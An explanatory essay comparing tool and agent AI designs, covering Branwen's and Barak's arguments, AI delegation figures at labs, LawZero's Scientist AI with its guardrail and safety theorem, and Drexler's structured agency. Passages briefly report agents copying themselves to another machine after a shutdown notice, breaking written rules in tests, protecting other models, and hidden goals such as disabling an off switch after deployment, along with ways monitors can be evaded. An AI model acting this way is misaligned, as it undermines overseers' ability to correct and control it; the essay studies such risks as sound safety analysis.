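Fixed data can also have gaps. Go players avoid terrible moves, so records of human games barely contain them, and a program trained only on those records may respond badly when an opponent plays one. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. The problem is worse for a robot arm, because a collection of random arm movements might not include a single successful grip.

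Much of Branwen's evidence is weaker than this, because the essay counts almost any choice as an action. It counts attention, the mechanism by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. But a network that gives more weight to one corner of a photograph has not acted on the world. Language models rely on attention throughout, and they learn to use it in pretraining, by predicting text. Its usefulness there is evidence that flexible computation helps, but a tool can have that too. Only cases where a system gathers its own data or tries things out bear on whether acting in the world makes it more intelligent.

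The system that explores can be separate from the one people use. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network reached grandmaster level without searching for moves, by learning from ratings produced by an engine that did search. A company could likewise let an agent run experiments and then train a tool on the records, though it would still have an agent in its laboratory.

### An agent can always decline to act

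Branwen also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can act as well. Where acting doesn't help, it can refrain and behave like a tool. If T is the set of policies open to the tool and A the set open to the agent, T lies inside A, so

best score in A ≥ best score in T.

This is correct, since extra options can't lower a maximum. But the inequality compares the best possible policies, and a real system has to learn its policy. Branwen therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn where it should stop acting and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

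To see what the conditions involve, imagine a help-desk tool that earns 1 point per case by suggesting an answer. An agent can instead change the customer's settings directly. There is a 50% chance that this earns 1.2 points per case and a 50% chance that it earns nothing, and the agent needs 20 cases to find out which. Over N cases its average total is

0.5 × 1.2N + 0.5 × (N − 20) = 1.1N − 10,

while the tool earns N. The agent is ahead on average only after 100 cases. If acting turns out to be useless, it stays 20 points behind for good, even though it has learned to behave exactly like the tool. A small chance of wiping a customer's account during those 20 trials would push the break-even point back much further.

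The proof also needs an assumption that Branwen doesn't list, that being able to act has no disadvantages in itself. A hospital might let a program read every patient's file only if the program has no way to send anything out. A tool would then get better data than an agent. The agent couldn't get the same access by promising not to send anything, because the hospital couldn't be sure it would keep the promise. In cases like this, T no longer lies inside A, so the inequality doesn't apply.

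### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered Branwen in the discussion of a 2023 post, *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*. Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. They disagree about where the intelligence comes from. Barak thinks it grows with the computing power that goes into a model, and that the best way to use that power is to train the model to predict existing data. Nobody could run trillions of training steps if the system had to act and wait for a reward at each one.

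Barak compares a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift is the pretrained predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation, and the adapter is the further training that makes it useful. An agent built on such a model gets its strength from a part that only predicts. One reader replied that the distinction between predictor and agent may not matter much in practice, because anyone can turn the predictor into an agent and competition gives them a reason to.

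Barak described the models of 2023 well, and he and Branwen agree more than they seem to. Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but recommends it for learning to control things. Developers have since combined prediction and reinforcement learning, roughly in that order.

The balance has shifted towards rewards, though. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, discusses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, based on how long they take people. According to the post, that length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computation.

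If that explanation is right, reinforcement learning was still a fairly small part of the cost of training, as Barak said, but it produced much of the progress on long tasks. That progress matters because a model that knows a great deal but can't finish a day's work makes a poor agent. Barak's 99.9% measures what each stage of training cost, not how much it contributed.

Branwen also expected agents to help design AI systems, and some now do. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said in November 2026 that agents control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lab hasn't said how large that part is, and that Kavukcuoglu thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors,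 is still far away.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

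Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research in October. The next month, Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu meant less by "major factor" than the phrase suggests.

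Barak could still be right even if agents greatly speed up research. The agents choose experiments for a successor, which may get most of its knowledge from predicting text.

### Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. That looked like a good forecast for a while, because the first general systems that many people used were chatbots, which answered questions and left any action to the user. In 2023, one reader of the LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with half-foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen was winning because companies were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

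That reader was right. Coding agents came next, and then personal ones. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Meta has a rival agent called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

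Karnofsky was right on the more basic point that builders would have a choice. Companies had a working tool and put it in a scaffold anyway, as Branwen's economic argument predicts. But the early chatbots were never quite the tools Karnofsky had in mind, because training on users' approval gave them an incentive to please.

The other side of the 2012 debate didn't foresee these systems very well either. Another reader of the 2023 post recalled a story Nate Soares told in 2017 about filling a cauldron, meant to show how hard it is to give a machine a simple goal. The reader thought that a robot running on something like ChatGPT would just fill the cauldron, without flooding the room, and would stop if someone asked. The agents people have built so far mostly understand ordinary requests, though that is weak evidence about what more capable agents will do.

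Drexler made a rival forecast in 2019, which Branwen's reading list summarises as the view that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Google DeepMind, however, has moved away from specialisation. It used to have separate teams for projects such as protein folding and nuclear fusion, but Faisal reports that it now relies on one general-purpose approach for both science and products.

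### How much do people let agents do?

The number of people who have an agent is a poor measure of how much they delegate to it. Someone with a Muse account may have let it book a holiday or may never have used it after signing up. Programming has better figures, but even there, estimates of how much people delegate depend on what one counts.

In April 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Neither number shows how closely people directed the AI, since an engineer who dictates every function to a model and one who leaves an agent to work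 unattended would both report a lot of AI-written code.

Google reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). So even at a company with some of the best agents in the world and strong reasons to use them, agents handled only about one change in eight without that help.

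Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The company proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers publish this kind of figure, along with measures of how well people oversee the agents and where the computing power goes. Google's 12% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much. Both figures come from AI companies, whose staff know the systems unusually well. An insurance office probably delegates less, though a home user who connects an agent to an email account and forgets about it may delegate more.

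Google's October findings fit the review-time calculation. AI wrote most of the code, people still took part in most of the changes, and research as a whole did not get significantly faster. Slow experiments could also explain this result, so it is only suggestive. But two Google employees, Balahan and Seroter (2026), describe a similar shift in programming in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*. They write that how fast people write code hardly matters once an agent can produce hundreds of lines in seconds, and that reviewing, verifying and maintaining the code now matter instead. They recommend Google's programming language Go, partly because its strict compiler (the program that turns code into something a machine can run) helps make AI-written code reliable.

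Faster checking relieves some of the pressure to drop the reviewer. In the ten-hour job, with the machine's part already ten times faster, halving the review time cuts the total from 5.5 hours to 3. Dropping the review would then still make the job six times faster, compared with eleven times before the review was shortened.

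## Can a capable system be kept from becoming an agent?

Shorter reviews make it easier to keep a person in charge of an agent, but they don't change the agent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to change the system itself. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's main project, the Scientist AI, is a design for a system that understands the world very well but has no preference about what happens. In Fornasiere and colleagues' terms, the system would combine high intelligence with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

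Developers would first rewrite the training text, then train a predictor on it without feedback from the predictor's effects on the world. Separate software that people can read would take any actions.

### Recording who said what

Suppose the training text contains this line from an online advertisement: "Our pills cure back pain, so order today." In ordinary pretraining, a language model learns to continue "Our pills cure" with "back pain", and to follow a health claim with a push to buy. It learns both a doubtful claim and a piece of goal-directed behaviour, through the same objective that teaches it facts from a physics textbook.

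LawZero would rewrite the line before training, in a step it calls contextualization. The new version might read: "An advertisement on the seller's website stated in 2024: 'Our pills cure back pain, so order today.'" This statement is true even if the pills are useless. The predictor then learns that a seller made the claim, instead of learning to make the claim itself. It also has to explain why the seller made it, perhaps because the pills work or because sellers exaggerate.

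Only direct measurements, the results of programs that someone has run, and proven statements are still written as plain facts. Nearly everything else, including most of what scientists write, is recorded as something somebody said. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat those claims, while the predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make them.

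Whenever the data records a claim, training also makes the predictor estimate whether the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this could work. Say the predictor starts with a 10% chance that the pills work. Sellers advertise a cure 95% of the time if their pills work and 90% of the time if they don't. After the advertisement, the probability is

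0.1 × 0.95 ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.105.

A thousand more copies of the advertisement would add almost no evidence, because they all come from the same seller. A clinical trial is much better evidence. If trials like it find a benefit 80% of the time when pills work and 5% of the time when they don't, a positive result would raise the probability that these pills work from 10% to 64%.

Users could then ask about the pills themselves rather than what people say about them. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back a probability of 0.05. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Fornasiere and colleagues think it doesn't matter much if this component sometimes produces misleading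 or self-serving arguments, because the predictor evaluates them.

The approach is weakest on subjects with few measurements. On whether a politician plans to resign, for instance, the data may contain only people's statements. The predictor might then treat the factual form as another way of talking and go back to imitating people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that this is unlikely, because one fact can explain many statements by different people, but recommends testing for it. The paper also gives requirements for the rewriting but no finished procedure. The software that sorts the records will mistakenly label some claims as facts.

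### Training without feedback from the world

Rewriting the text is meant to stop imitation, but a predictor could still learn to influence the events it forecasts. LawZero compares this to a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. To prevent this, LawZero requires consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's outputs on the world never influence how developers update it. Developers fix the data before training starts and score the predictor only on how closely its predictions match the conclusions the data supports.

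The rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the predictor. The newspaper group that kept whichever model had the lowest error after a year would have broken the rule. A company that withdrew a version because customers disliked its answers would also have broken it, so the rule restricts business decisions as well as training.

Developers may use what happened after a forecast as data in a later training run. This could bring back the problem in the newspaper example, where a system retrained every month settled into making forecasts that caused bank runs. LawZero's safeguard is to treat each published forecast as a possible cause of what followed, so that the next predictor can learn that depositors panicked because of the forecast.

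*Safety from Honesty* also defines mathematically what it would mean for a predictor to favour an outcome. In one example, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor forecasts the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true because of how the world reacts to it. The predictor could steer the number towards 10 using only accurate forecasts, by giving a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above.

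The definition rules this out by swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand, in this case up and down. A neutral predictor must give the same chance of a rise at −5 as of a fall at 5. The steering predictor fails because it gives a 75% chance of the rise and a 25% chance of the fall. But a predictor that steered the number towards zero would pass, because it would steer equally strongly from either side. Real predictors will also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so the paper requires symmetry only of the training process.

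### Forecasts that take their own effects into account

A predictor that ignored the influence of its answers would have no reason to use that influence, but its answers would often be wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. The chance is 40% if nobody gets an answer, but under Heitzig's formula for how people react, announcing 40% lowers it to about 31%. A predictor that assumes nobody will read its answer would therefore answer 40%, which is too high once the investors have read it.

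Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking a different counterfactual question: how likely would the event be if the system output q? Developers ask this for many values of q. For the shaky bank, a good predictor would answer 30% for every published forecast below 50%, and 95% for the rest. These answers fully account for the forecast's influence. But the predictor doesn't choose which forecast depositors see, and its training never rewards it for what then happens to the bank, so it has no incentive to cause a panic.

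Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make sure such answers are accurate. If the newspaper publishes a forecast of 30%, everyone sees what happens next, but not what would have happened after a forecast of 60%. *Safety from Honesty* suggests setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data, though real depositors may react differently from the people or programs in those situations.

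The system also needs a way to choose which forecast to publish, because more than one may come true if announced. In the start-up example, 10%, 80% and 90% all would. LawZero leaves this choice to the scaffold, which follows written rules that people can audit. One possible rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. A newspaper using that rule would publish 30% to prevent a bank run. The system as a whole would then be steering events, although its readers could find out what rule it used.

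Heitzig would rather remove the system's choice by having it answer with a set of probabilities instead of one. This is the smallest set that meets two conditions: whichever part of it readers act on, the resulting probability is in the set, and every value in the set results from readers acting on some part of it. For the start-up, the set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the calculation starts from the 40% chance and never reaches them. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast runs from 10% to 90%, which would be of little use to the founder. The drawback of Heitzig's method is that the founder may learn much less than from a single forecast.

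### The scaffold and its guardrail

The predictor only returns probabilities. The scaffold controls which queries it receives and whether its answers are released. As a guardrail, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful event with and without the release of an answer. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

In LawZero's example, a user lists some steps and asks whether they would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. The comparison is between the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds about 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7.

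This assumes that saying nothing is the safe option. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. One such case might be a doctor asking about a dangerous drug interaction in the middle of the night.

LawZero plans to use the guardrail first on other companies' agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposes would cause harm, and block any action above a set limit. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that existing monitors are either less capable than the agent, which may find a way past them, or so similar to it that people have no more reason to trust the monitor than the agent.

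### The safety theorem

Training could still produce a bad predictor by accident. *Safety from Honesty* sets a limit on how likely this is. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a formal safety case.

The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities cover the whole period of use and come from an ideal predictor that draws exactly the right conclusions from the data, so hazards that the data doesn't reveal don't count.

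The theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If all the networks that training could start from, with their adjustable numbers set at random, are grouped by how badly they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

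The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot gradually harms the mental health of 100 people, and the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them for this to happen. If 1% of the networks in a group made any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

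The paper calls this an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is also the weakest part of the argument, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might lead a network to misjudge all 10,000 messages. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous networks could be much more common if the harmful mistakes match the ways networks in a group often differ.

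C depends on the assumption that training never greatly increases the share of dangerous predictors in any group. The paper argues that this is plausible because consequence-invariant training gets no signal about which predictors would cause harm. Given this assumption, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. The theorem therefore identifies which two quantities have to be small, but the evidence that they are small has to come from elsewhere.

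That evidence will be hard to get, because nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. Almost no random network predicts well, so ordinary random sampling would practically never find networks from the low-error groups, which matter most.

The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the assumption about training. With enough training, the predictor approaches the ideal one, and so becomes as safe as the ideal one would be behind the same guardrail. This result does not cover how the predictor might behave before then, and it still assumes that the ideal predictor is safe enough. Even if the risk from each answer is acceptable, the total risk from many answers could be unacceptable.

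The paper also explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people misusing accurate answers, inputs designed to trick the system, several predictors influencing one another, and agents built on top of the predictor.

### What LawZero has built so far

*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments. LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the study didn't test the Scientist AI.

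In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. According to Be Giant, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build a rough version of its design early, and that the mathematics probably won't apply to it. One cheap way to do this would be to retrain an existing language model on rewritten text. That model would already have learned to imitate people, whereas the full design starts from a random network. The experiment could therefore show whether the method makes a model more honest, but not whether a model trained this way from scratch would have no goals.

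### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone who can ask a predictor about the consequences of actions can build an agent from it, as Tallinn pointed out with the "master" program. Bengio accepts this and plans to build such an agent. A scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action achieves the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and then carry out the best one.

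A search for the best action is also a search for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the scaffold compares 10,000 plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of the harmful ones, so ten get through. If harmful shortcuts tend to work better than honest methods, the plan most likely to succeed may well be one of those ten.

Bengio answers that the system should also estimate how reliable its own judgement is, and reject plans it is unsure about. LawZero would train the part that proposes actions together with the guardrail, so that training doesn't push it towards harmful actions that the guardrail would miss. Bengio says that the same kind of mathematics gives this agent similar guarantees, but the theorem in *Safety from Honesty* covers only the predictor. Neither measure would stop someone from removing the guardrail and telling the system to fend for itself. Bengio thinks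 only laws and international agreements can address that danger.

The next objection is that companies won't use a safer system if it is less capable or more expensive. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does now, because LawZero would change only the data and the objective. Adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the cost of computation, though a monitor that specialises in predicting harm might cost less. A full agent would need as much computing power as the leading models do, and LawZero can't afford that much, so Bengio hopes to persuade companies, governments or donors with smaller demonstrations.

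*Safety from Honesty* argues that the rewriting loses no information, and that an accurate predictor could in principle reproduce ordinary next-word prediction. If that is right, the predictor need not know less than a language model, but it might still get less done, because it can't be trained with the reinforcement learning that seems to have helped other models with long tasks. Its scaffold could still search databases, run programs, and feed the results back as evidence. Nobody has shown that such a system could finish a day's programming, and companies under competitive pressure to build agents will want to see that before they switch.

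### Could hidden goals arise anyway?

The network that learned only to predict Stockfish's ratings still played as if it preferred winning. Similarly, a predictor that understands people well could give a usable plan to someone who asked what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug, even though the predictor has no goal of making drugs. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore stop members of the public from asking how agents would behave. That would be a serious restriction, because many useful forecasts, from election results to customer demand, are about what people will do.

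A predictor might also develop a goal of its own. LawZero's main reply is that a random network has no coherent goals and training rewards only accuracy, so it would tend to remove any goal that made the predictions less accurate. But this argument doesn't apply to a goal that has no effect on predictions during training, like the one that would have led a system to disable its off switch only after it left the laboratory.

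*Safety from Honesty* tries to close this gap by including questions about harm in the training and penalising inconsistent answers. A predictor that gave a deceptive answer about one danger would have to keep it consistent with all its other predictions, and justify its conclusions through intermediate statements that people can inspect. How well this works depends on whether the training questions cover the situations in which a hidden goal would matter, and nobody has tested that yet.

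A network may also contain knowledge that it never puts into words. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a Scientist AI might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie, so people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. This is true of the ideal predictor by definition, but *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that part of a real network might pursue a goal while producing explanations that look reasonable. It relies on the argument that such networks are rare.

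### Drexler's division of labour

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, Drexler argued that advanced AI need not take the form of a single agent. Developers could build a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. None of these services would have to be free of goals. One service would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could learn to do anything a general agent could.

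Companies have since moved towards general-purpose models, but Drexler's 2026 proposal, structured agency, depends less on specialisation because it divides the work by role. Separate systems plan, decide, execute and assess, each with limited authority, and people make the choices. Large construction projects already work roughly like this. Architects draw up designs, a client picks one, contractors build it and inspectors check the result.

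Under this arrangement, the translation system that copied itself to a second machine would have had permission to use only the first. When the shutdown notice arrived, a planning system could have suggested moving the work, and a person could have agreed or refused. But the limits would have to be real permissions, not just written rules, because some agents broke written rules in the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

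The arrangement also depends on the systems checking one another honestly. This is doubtful if they are all copies of one model, especially since researchers have found models acting to protect other models. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can prevent such collusion by using systems that differ in training and knowledge. The arrangement can also fail because of the people in it, since a manager who approves every plan without reading it in effect lets the systems decide.

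The two designs deal with different sources of autonomous behaviour:

| Source of autonomy | Scientist AI | Drexler's structured agency |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drives | Adds none | Adds none |
| Imitation of people | Aims to remove it by rewriting the text | Leaves it in the models but limits what they can do |
| Rewards for results | Removes them from the predictor's training | Allows them for bounded tasks |
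| Instrumental goals | Removes them if the predictor really has no goal; an agent built on it could have them | Reduces them by limiting each system's task, time and resources |
| Scaffolds and instructions | Keeps them, in code that people can inspect | Keeps them, with people choosing between plans |

Structured agency is easier to try now, because companies can build it from existing models and ordinary access controls. But it gives less protection if one of those models is capable enough to get around its permissions or mislead the person who chooses. The Scientist AI is meant to remove the motive for doing so, but LawZero has yet to show that it can build one. If it succeeds, companies could use the Scientist AI as the assessor in Drexler's arrangement, the role in which a system with no stake in the plan would be most useful.
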